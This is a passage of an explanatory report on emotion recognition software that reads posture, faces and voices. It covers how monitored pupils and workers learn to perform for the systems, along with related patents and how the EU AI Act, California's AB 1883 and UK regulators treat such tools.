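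The people who change their behaviour are mostly those the system was meant to detect. An upright posture therefore becomes weaker evidence of interest, even as rising scores make the system appear to work. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart: a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure.

The link between posture and attention need not disappear entirely, because pretending takes effort. A tired pupil finds it harder to sit upright for 40 minutes than an alert one does, so their postures may still differ. Zhang Haopeng, a manager at Hanwang, made roughly this argument when Sixth Tone asked him about pupils who act attentive. Anyone can pretend for an hour or two, he said, but he would respect a pupil who kept it up for eight hours a day. He added that the pretence might one day become a real habit, which would be the end result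 of deep acting.

Zhang's argument depends on how often the software checks the class. A Hanwang technician said Hikvision's software checked only every 30 seconds, while his own company's checked every second. If he was right about his competitor, a pupil who put his head down for ten seconds would escape notice two times out of three. More frequent checks make faking harder, but they also make the remaining differences between pupils' scores depend more on stamina and acting skill.

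### What monitored workers say

The best evidence of adaptation at work comes from *Emotion AI at Work* (Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi, 2023), which is based on interviews with 15 US workers in 2021, each about 90 minutes long. Six knew their employers used software to infer their emotions. The other nine imagined how such software would affect them, drawing on the monitoring they already experienced.

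One of the six was a teacher whose employer analysed her face and voice during remote lessons as part of her performance metrics. She disagreed with an automated lesson plan and did not want her employer to know, so she lowered her voice and tried to control her expression. Her employer also used the results to tell teachers how they should feel about their lesson plans, and warned that they might not be rehired. A customer service agent described getting a prompt to smile more when the software rated her as not perky enough.

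The workers could not see what the software recorded or how their employers used it, so they kept up a positive display all the time. Someone who knows which movements give them away can suppress just those, as Ekman and Friesen expected, but these workers did not know and had to control everything they showed.

The customer service agent said the monitoring "drains the snot out of" her. She is Black, and she had to stay upbeat for the software even when customers insulted her or refused her help because of her race. A healthcare aide described a pregnant colleague whose employer complained that she was not warm enough with patients. The colleague felt forced to reveal her pregnancy to explain the readings. Her employer told her to improve or quit. She tried to improve but eventually left, which suggests that some people cannot produce the required display on demand, even when their job depends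 on it.

The teacher also said she felt she was not allowed even to have negative emotions at work, whether or not she showed them. Roemmich and colleagues call this a chilling effect on felt emotion. Her account suggests pressure towards deep acting, but the interviews cannot show whether her feelings changed or only how she thought about them.

These accounts show that some monitored workers perform for the software, but not how much this reduces the software's accuracy, because Roemmich and colleagues had no access to the recordings or the employers' scores. Six people are too few to show how common the response is, and the monitoring they described mostly involved faces and voices rather than posture.

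A larger study, *Data Subjects' Perspectives on Emotion AI Use in the Workplace* (Corvite and colleagues, 2023), analysed written answers from 395 people. Of these, 289 formed a representative sample, and the researchers added 106 more from groups such as people of colour and people with experience of mental illness. About 32% saw no benefit to themselves in an employer inferring their emotions. Others hoped for earlier diagnosis of illness or safer workplaces, but also had worries. Participants expected either to conform to such systems or to refuse them. In an article for the University of Michigan School of Information, Andalibi quotes a participant with several health conditions who thought that knowing about the analysis would "ironically have a negative effect" on their mental health.

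In another article for the school, Andalibi also writes that trying to get favourable readings from the system distracts people and harms their work. The survey participants were only predicting this, since the researchers had asked them to imagine software that analysed their speech or their faces, and no scenario involved body movement.

Boyd and Andalibi argue that monitored employees must meet two standards that may differ, a human supervisor's and the software's. People in groups that the software misreads more often would have to do more extra acting. An autistic worker, for example, or someone whose disability affects their posture, might have to move in ways that look odd to colleagues to get a normal score. Boyd and Andalibi present this as speculation and call for research with workers to test it.

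### Patents that read posture

A set of 86 US patent applications, filed between 1998 and 2020, described technology that would infer the emotions of workers or job candidates. Speech was an input in 37 of them, facial images in 25, and posture, gestures or other body movements in 21. Nineteen described using the results in performance evaluations. One proposed combining gestures with facial images, speech and bodily measurements to detect tiredness, stress, disrespect and a "negative attitude to work". Under that proposal, employers could use the results to decide whom to lay off and whom to promote.

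Many applicants claimed their technology could reveal feelings a person was hiding. One proposed system would estimate separate probabilities for "expressed" and "experienced" emotions, which at least treats the two as distinct. To learn the difference, a system would need examples in which the developers knew both the expressed and the experienced emotion, but 41 of the 86 applications did not describe their training data.

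One applicant planned to have people label the emotions in their own writing, reasoning that only the author knows what they felt and that the author has no reason to lie. Boyd and Andalibi object that employees may be less open if their employer can penalise certain emotions. Monitoring can therefore distort the labels as well as the displays. Someone who smiles for the camera all day will probably also tick "satisfied" on the form, so the two would match in the system's training data. Some of the proposed systems would also keep updating their models with users' data, so a model first trained on spontaneous behaviour could gradually learn to treat managed behaviour as normal.

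The Irish Times' *Workplace mood-monitoring tech may not be something to smile about* (2026) lists recent patent filings for mood-monitoring technology by Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Meta. Microsoft's would record body language and facial expressions in meetings, Amazon's and Nvidia's would use voices and other sound, and Meta's would use a wearable device that also records the wearer's surroundings. The newspaper notes that most patents never become products, so the filings are better evidence of what companies are considering than of what offices use. But the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1883* (2026), an analysis of a bill on workplace surveillance, states that some workplaces already use webcams to capture "body shifts", eye movements and expressions to judge whether employees are attentive.

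A Microsoft filing describes software that would let people manage their emotional displays with a setting. According to The Daily Upside, users whose resting face looks like a frown could have the software treat it as neutral, and they could keep negative emotions out of their on-screen animations.

A forced smile has been enough to fool some commercial systems. A mood-tracking prototype developed by the office-rental company WeWork gave a high score to an uncomfortable smile, according to The Irish Times. In the showroom of Ovopark, a Chinese company that sells cameras to shops, the software labelled Sixth Tone's reporter angry until the reporter smiled more broadly at a saleswoman's suggestion. The label then changed to happy, and changed back whenever the reporter relaxed. Each of these is a single demonstration, and both systems analyse faces rather than body movement.

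### The case for monitoring

Employers say that detailed monitoring improves safety and helps them reward good work. Developers also describe gentler uses. IBM's *The workplace learns to feel* reports that the researcher Aniket Bera and his team first built emotion-sensing models to flag burnout, and are now testing an assistant that joins meetings and looks for signs such as slumped posture or drifting eye contact. If a group seems to have lost interest, the assistant may suggest slowing down. People have little reason to fake interest for such an assistant, and a bored team might even exaggerate its slump. But if a manager can look up who slumped, people do have a reason to fake interest.

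The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, a prominent critic of emotion recognition, accepts in Scientific American's *Your Boss Wants to Spy on Your Inner Feelings* that combining many people's reactions is more accurate than judging individuals. Averaging cancels out errors that go in different directions, but it does not help when everyone sits up for the same reason, such as their school ranking classes on a screen in the hallway.

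Jeffrey Stanton, who studies workplace monitoring at Syracuse University, told the Irish Times columnist that cameras tracking expressions could be useful if employers involved workers in the decision and did not use the results for "negative feedback". Those conditions would remove the fear that Roemmich and colleagues' interviewees described. But if employers used the results only to give rewards, workers would still have a reason to fake smiles, because those who didn't smile would miss the bonus.

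In some jobs, the employer may want to measure how well a candidate can act. Airtame, a company that makes screen-sharing equipment, used software to derive personality scores from job candidates' faces, voices and words in short video interviews. Mark Gray, who then ran its hiring, told Scientific American that the scores of several new sales staff matched their later performance at work. A candidate who can act agreeable for a camera may well be able to do it for customers. However, Gray's evidence is weak because it covers only a handful of people, all of whom were hired. Coaching could also weaken the link between scores and job performance, and job coaches in South Korea already have clients rehearse for AI interviews.

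### Tired drivers

Fatigue monitoring is the use in which people are least likely to benefit from faking. InternetUA's *На роботі можуть стежити за кожною вашою реакцією* (2026) describes cameras in trucks that analyse the driver's face for signs of tiredness or lost concentration. An alarm that wakes a driver who is nodding off protects him, so he gains nothing by fooling it. Fooling it would also be difficult, because a person who is falling asleep cannot choose to keep his eyes open for long. Tiredness is a bodily state rather than an emotion, and a driver alone in his cab is not subject to display rules about how to look. EU law bans software that infers workers' emotions but makes an exception for safety.

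These advantages depend on what happens after the alarm. If it also notifies an employer who docks the driver's pay or cancels his next trip, he has a reason to hide his tiredness, and the pupils in Hangzhou showed that people can hold off sleep until the next break. A driver who forces his eyes open may pass the check while still reacting too slowly. One of Roemmich and colleagues' interviewees, a supervisor of workers around dangerous machinery, thought that detecting fatigue could prevent accidents, but she worried about the software because people often thought she was upset when she was happy. If her employer used a system like the one in the patent application, which lists tiredness alongside disrespect as information for deciding on layoffs, her staff would have good reason to hide their fatigue.

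## Laws in the European Union, the United Kingdom and California

An employer in the European Union could not lawfully use software that watches workers' posture and gestures for a "negative attitude to work", as one of the patent applications proposed. Employers in California will face a similar ban from January 2027. The United Kingdom has no law aimed at such software, so an employer there would have to justify using it under general data protection law. The three also have different requirements for systems that remain legal, such as evidence of accuracy or notice to the people being watched.

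### Detecting a slump, inferring boredom

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system meant to identify or infer people's "emotions or intentions" from their biometric data (measurements of the body or behaviour). The definition therefore covers systems that look for hidden plans or hidden feelings.

The Act opens with recitals, numbered paragraphs that explain its purpose and help courts interpret it. Recital 18 excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue from the definition. It also excludes "the mere detection of readily apparent expressions, gestures or movements", unless the detection is used to identify or infer emotions.

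In February 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, published guidelines with examples of where this line falls. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final word, according to the Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025). Under the guidelines, *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, a broadcaster that counts how often its newsreaders smile is not recognising emotions. Software does recognise emotions if it infers from gestures, a frown or a missing smile that an employee is angry with customers, or from a student's voice or gestures that the student is furious and about to become violent.

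By this test, the simplified system at Hangzhou No. 11, which penalised pupils only for lying on their desks, would not be emotion recognition, but a version that reported those pupils as bored would be. Similarly, in micro-gesture analysis, naming a tennis player's gesture is detection, while inferring the player's emotional state from it, which is less reliable, is emotion recognition.

Companies may still try to get around the ban. For example, software could send a manager a weekly count of how often each worker slumps, and the manager could use it to decide who is demotivated. The software would not infer an emotion itself, even though the count has no other use. The Commission writes that the ban covers gestures "used for" inferring emotions. That might include the manager's use of the count, but none of the Commission's examples involves a person making the inference. The Commission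 does say that companies cannot avoid the ban by calling the output an "attitude" instead of an emotion.

### Do skeleton data count as biometric data?

Some researchers mask faces or keep only joint positions to protect people's privacy. This almost certainly does not remove a system from the Act's scope, because the Act defines biometric data as personal data resulting from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. Software that extracts joint positions from video does this kind of processing, and its output describes how a person moves. The Commission names gait as an example of behavioural biometrics and states that software inferring emotions from "body postures or movements" relies on biometric data.

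The data must also be personal, meaning that they concern someone identifiable. An employer who knows who sits at a desk can identify the person whose movements are recorded there. It is less clear whether data about a stranger in a station are personal if the operator deletes the video and keeps only the joint positions. But a person's walk can be enough to identify them. The *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025), from the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, mentions technology that could help police identify unknown people by the way they walk.

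Data protection law defines biometric data more narrowly than the EU's AI Act does. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the UK's Data Protection Act 2018, data are biometric only if they allow or confirm a person's unique identification. A short recording of a seated person's joints may be too coarse to identify them. It could then be biometric data under the AI Act but ordinary personal data under the GDPR, without the extra protection for biometric data used for identification.

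The article that bans emotion recognition at work refers to AI systems that "infer emotions" and does not mention biometric data. For consistency with the rest of the Act, the Commission interprets the ban as applying only to systems that use biometric data, so software that judges an employee's mood from the content of emails is not covered. This interpretation does not affect systems that analyse body movement, which counts as biometric data.

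### The ban at work and in education

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited the sale and use of AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Recital 44 bases the ban partly on doubts about the science, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and even one person does so differently at different times. It lists "limited reliability, the lack of specificity and the limited generalisability" as key shortcomings. A slumped posture, for example, lacks specificity because it can have many causes besides sadness, and a system has limited generalisability if its accuracy falls on new people or in new settings. The recital does not mention people who deliberately hide or fake an emotion.

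The ban also rests on the imbalance of power between employers and workers, and between schools and pupils, so the Commission interprets both settings broadly. The workplace includes cars, temporary sites and video calls, and the ban protects contractors, trainees, volunteers and job applicants as well as employees. A private customer may use a language-learning app that infers emotions, but a school may not require its pupils to use it. Schools also may not use AI to infer pupils' interest and attention, so the original system at Hangzhou No. 11 would be banned in the EU.

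The Commission considers it illegal to infer the emotional tone of hybrid meetings from voices and images, even if the aim is to prevent conflict. The meeting assistant that IBM describes, which looks for slumped posture and drifting eye contact, would therefore be hard to use in a European office. Software that looks for burnout or depression among staff is also banned, because the Commission limits the medical exception to therapeutic uses of certified medical devices.

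The safety exception covers threats to life and health, but not theft or fraud. An employer may measure stress if a lapse of concentration would be dangerous, for instance near heavy machinery or toxic chemicals, but may not use the results to judge performance. The employer must also consider whether a less intrusive method would work, and limit how long the monitoring lasts and how many people it covers.

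Screening staff at a nuclear power station with VibraImage, as NEC did in Japan, would be a hard case under this exception. An accident could endanger lives, but the employer would have to show that the screening was necessary for safety, which would be difficult without evidence that the scores are valid.

An alarm for drowsy drivers doesn't need the safety exception, because the Act treats fatigue as a physical state, not an emotion. If the same software also reported that the driver resented his job, the ban would apply to that function.

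The Commission also allows trainee actors, trainee teachers and call-centre staff to practise with emotion recognition, provided the results cannot affect their grades or careers. They need to know only how the emotions they display come across.

### Checkpoints, shops and the police

Outside work and education, emotion recognition is legal but classed as "high-risk", which brings duties on testing, documentation and human oversight. The Commission gives examples of what is allowed. A call centre may track its customers' anger but not its agents'. A bank may use cameras to look for customers who seem about to commit a robbery, if it adds safeguards and does not track its staff. Stadium operators may screen crowds for aggression even if the cameras unavoidably pick up security guards at work.

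The ban therefore does not apply at a checkpoint or in a police interview, where people may have the strongest reasons to control what they show. Some of these uses may fall under another ban in the Act, which prohibits AI systems from predicting whether someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or an assessment of personality traits. The Commission allows AI to support a human assessment based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. It also accepts software that flags suspicious, dangerous behaviour in a crowd if a person reviews the result.

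A "suspect" score based on tiny head movements fits poorly with that exception, because a trembling head is not a fact linked to any crime. The proposal by VibraImage's developers to identify people predisposed to commit crimes looks even closer to what the Act forbids. A vendor could answer that its score measures a passing state and only helps a guard decide whom to watch. That argument would move the system back into the high-risk category.

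### Delayed duties and existing systems

The high-risk duties were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes emotion recognition, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. Lawmakers said that technical standards and national supervisory bodies were not ready and that the burden on companies was heavier than expected. The regulation's new bans concern AI-generated sexual images, and it does not change the ban on emotion recognition.

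A company that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a type and model before the duties begin can also keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design does not change significantly. The 2024 text gave systems intended for public authorities until August 2030 to comply.

This concession favours companies that don't change their systems. A company that launches a stress detector in mid-2027 could keep selling it unchanged to private venues for years. A competitor that redesigned its detector because people had learned to fool it would have to meet all the requirements.

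Since August 2025, national authorities have been able to fine companies that violate the ban up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, which calls enforcement highly fragmented. Published accounts of the ban describe no fines imposed for emotion recognition.

### California's AB 1883

California's AB 1883 became law on 30 September 2026 as chapter 853 of that year's statutes. It forbids employers to use AI surveillance tools on employees to recognise, infer or predict "an individual's emotional state", or to collect data from their nervous systems. The text sets no starting date, so the law should take effect on 1 January 2027 under California's usual rule (*California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*).

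The law covers private companies, labour contractors, cities, school districts, state universities and every branch of the state government. It protects employees. An earlier version, summarised by the California State Assembly, also named independent contractors. The law does not mention job applicants, whom the EU ban protects.

The law has two exceptions. One allows surveillance tools where they are reasonably necessary to comply with federal law or a federal contract on aircraft development, defence, space or national security. The other allows tools used "to ensure safety". The law does not define safety or require that a tool be necessary or the least intrusive option. An employer could argue that software predicting aggression among staff qualifies, and a court would have to decide how far the exception goes.

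Earlier versions of the bill also restricted gait analysis. The California Legislature's analysis of an early version defined gait recognition as technology that identifies a worker from the shape and movement of the body, so the original concern was identification. By April 2026, the bill prohibited employers from inferring anything about a person from their gait. The final text does not mention gait.

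Employers still may not infer emotions from gait, because the ban covers inferring emotions from any signal. But they may now identify employees by their walk, or infer an injury from it, without breaking this law. In a later analysis by the California Legislature, the bill's sponsor gave the example of a gait recognition company that promoted its tools as a way to identify health risks.

The change also leaves room for vendors to relabel what they measure. Sad people tend to take shorter, slower steps, but so do tired or injured people. A vendor could sell the same measurement as a "fatigue" score, which is probably legal, and a manager could still treat a low-scoring employee as unhappy. The law does not define "emotional state", so it is unclear whether "disengaged" counts as one.

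The Labor Commissioner, who enforces the state's employment law, and public prosecutors can seek a penalty of up to $500 for each violation. They can also ask a court for an injunction, punitive damages and lawyers' fees. The legislature removed a provision that expressly let employees sue, although an employee may receive the penalty. If each monitored employee counted as one violation, an employer that monitored 200 employees would risk $100,000, far less than the European maximum. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *California passes AB 1883 targeting AI workplace surveillance of employees* emphasises that other AI surveillance remains legal.

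The table shows how the two laws treat some uses of movement data.

| What the software does | EU AI Act | AB 1883 |
|---|---|---|
| Counts how often a shop worker slumps | Not emotion recognition | Not banned |
| Infers from the slumps that the worker is unhappy | Banned | Banned |
| Infers from gestures that a job applicant is nervous | Banned | Protects only employees |
| Infers from posture whether a pupil is interested | Banned | Does not apply |
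| Infers from gait that a worker has injured a knee | Not emotion recognition | Not banned |
| Infers from gait that a traveller is afraid | High-risk duties from December 2027 | Does not apply |

### The UK regulator's warning

In October 2022, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in the UK, warned organisations to assess the risks of emotion analysis before using it. The ICO's *Immature biometric technologies could be discriminating against people* (2022) lists gait analysis among the techniques concerned, along with software that uses body position, speech, and eye and head movements when registering students for exams. Stephen Bonner, then deputy commissioner, said these technologies "may not work yet, or indeed ever" and that he had not seen any that met the requirements of data protection law. He told BBC News (*UK watchdog warns of emotion-analysis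 tech risks*) that the worst were little better than a fortune-telling fish, the plastic novelty found in Christmas crackers.

The warning didn't create a ban. The ICO's later biometric guidance deals with recognising who someone is. In 2025, the ICO's *Where we will focus* called the science behind emotion recognition "highly contested" and singled out its use in recruitment. In *Our plan of action*, the ICO promised to "set a high bar" for AI that infers emotions or intentions from physical or behavioural characteristics, and to act where such systems cause harm. But its *AI and biometrics strategy update*, published in March 2026, lists no action against an emotion recognition system.

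The ICO may have had little to act on in recruitment. According to its *Key findings*, the employers it spoke to were not using emotion detection in video interviews, though some used software that judged candidates' personality from the language, tone and content of their speech. The employers took part voluntarily, so those with the most questionable tools may have stayed away.

In December 2025, as part of a separate reform of police use, the Home Office asked whether new rules for facial recognition should extend to "inferential" technology, which analyses the body and its movements to infer emotions or actions. Its examples were detecting that someone has collapsed, is pacing at a known suicide spot, or is lying in a polygraph test.

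The examples differ greatly in how much a camera or sensor can establish. It can detect that a person has collapsed. It can also detect pacing, but people pace while waiting for a friend, and someone who has decided to die may stand still. Research on deception cues shows that lying has no distinctive visible sign. Errors also differ in how much harm they do. An officer who checks on a person waiting for a friend does little harm, but an innocent suspect whom a machine labels a liar may be in serious trouble.

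In *Information Commissioner’s response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026), the ICO supported including inferential technology in the framework and asked for more specific law on when the police may use it. It cited a survey in which 40% of people were uncomfortable with predictions about their emotional state, and the same share with inferences from their observed behaviour. It also warned that emotional AI might reveal sensitive information through "subconscious behaviours and responses" while relying on contested analysis. The privacy risk arises if movement reveals hidden feelings and the system can detect them; if movement doesn't reveal them, the risk is that the system makes false claims about people.

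In November 2026, the UK government announced an independent watchdog for police use of "current and future technologies" in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) reports that a Police Reform Bill would cover law enforcement and some safeguarding uses in England and Wales, with a separate code for businesses. The commissioner who oversees biometrics and surveillance cameras supported the plan but wanted lawmakers to define the safeguards.

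### What a developer has to prove

AB 1883 has no accuracy requirement because the Labor Commissioner only has to show that an employer's software inferred emotions, whether or not the inferences were correct. The Commissioner therefore does not have to find out what a person really felt, which is a problem in most research on the subject.

The AI Act addresses that problem for high-risk systems. It requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and developers must state that level, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use. Their data must represent the people and setting the system is intended for. They must also state what they assume the data measure. A developer who trains a system on observers' labels would therefore have to say whether those labels represent what people felt or what they appeared to feel.

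However, the Act sets no minimum score and does not specify the ground truth. In a hypothetical test, a company runs its software on 1,000 clips labelled by observers. In 100 of them, people hide anger behind a smile, and the observers label them all happy. The software agrees with the observers on 90% of the clips, including 90 of those 100. The company can declare 90% accuracy, although the software missed the anger of at least 90 of the 100 people hiding it and would be of little use to an airport trying to find such people.

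How far the Act prevents this depends on the company's declared purpose. A company that sells a detector of hidden stress would struggle to argue that clips of actors represent the people the detector will be used on. If it sold the same software for assessing visible mood, observers' labels would be a reasonable standard, but a buyer might still use the software to look for hidden feelings. Biometric systems are the only ones on the Act's list of sensitive uses that may currently need an outside assessor's approval. The assessor could ask how the company chose its test participants.

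The Act does not specifically require tests on people who hide or fake emotions. Its closest provisions, on robustness, require high-risk systems to cope as far as possible with errors that arise from their interaction with people, and developers to guard against inputs designed to make a model fail. The second rule is about cyberattacks by unauthorised outsiders, so it would be unreasonable to apply it to a traveller who smiles to look calm, even though the smile is in a sense such an input. A better legal argument for testing on people who hide their emotions is that a checkpoint system will be used on many of them, so a test that includes none does not represent the system's setting.

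UK data protection law requires the police to show that their use of personal data is accurate, effective and strictly necessary, and that no less intrusive method would work. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) wants the new framework to include independent testing of new technologies, and suggests that the new oversight body could set technical standards. These could include tests on people who hide what they feel, but the ICO has not proposed this.

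### What happens when people are told

The AI Act also requires anyone who uses an emotion recognition system to inform the people exposed to it, as *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a scholarly introduction to the Act, explains. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026, except to systems that the law permits for detecting, preventing or investigating crimes. The July amendments delayed a different transparency duty, on marking AI-generated content, and only for systems already on the market. AB 1883 does not require employers to notify employees, who would learn of a legal safety system only if other rules required notice or their employer told them.

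A notice protects people's right to know, but it can also change the behaviour that the system measures, as happened with the pupils in Hangzhou. The Act requires users to disclose that a system is operating, but not what it measures, such as how often people touch their necks. People who receive such a notice therefore don't know which movements to control, much like the monitored workers.

If a developer tested the system on people who did not know that software was analysing their movements, the accuracy figure in the instructions applies to a situation that the law mostly forbids. Tests should use participants who have read the same notice as the people the system will watch. The Act's requirement that data fit the intended setting could support such a rule, but the Act does not state it explicitly.

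### Arguments for a wider ban

Some campaigners want governments to go further. Privacy International, a British charity, lists inferential technologies among the police tools that the UK should prohibit. The digital rights groups Open Rights Group and EDRi treat emotion recognition as a form of biometric categorisation, which they say threatens dignity and carries a severe risk of discrimination (*ORG EDRi response to ICO TI Foresight biometrics call for views*, 2022).

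Recital 44 contains an argument for a wider ban. If emotion recognition is unreliable because expressions vary between people and situations, it is just as unreliable at an airport as in an office. The Commission justifies limiting the ban to work and education by the imbalance of power there, but a traveller facing a border guard or a suspect facing a detective has little power either. A wrong reading may also have worse consequences for them than for an employee wrongly labelled as irritable.

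Companies object that the existing rules are burdensome. The EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems partly because developers could not prepare properly without agreed standards, and a developer of emotion recognition can fairly ask what score is "appropriate" when no standard defines it. Supporters of the technology can also point to useful systems that a total ban would remove. The Commission mentions tools that help autistic people understand others' emotions, and some workers in the survey by Corvite and colleagues hoped monitoring would lead to earlier diagnosis of illness.

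A wider ban would also cover uses where only the displayed emotion matters. Read literally, the Act's definition could include software that searches films for angry scenes, because it infers emotions from the movements of identifiable actors. The Act lets developers argue that a listed system poses no significant risk if they document their reasons. A similar exemption could accompany a ban on claims about hidden feelings.

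The choice between a ban and high-risk duties depends largely on whether accuracy tests can identify systems that do not work. Under strict tests on people who are hiding something, a company would have to show that its checkpoint system detects concealed fear or withdraw the claim, and a system that succeeded would still be allowed. If systems were tested against observers' labels instead, an ineffective one could score well and receive a certificate to show to buyers. Until regulators or standards bodies decide which kind of test counts, critics have good reason to prefer a ban on police and border use.
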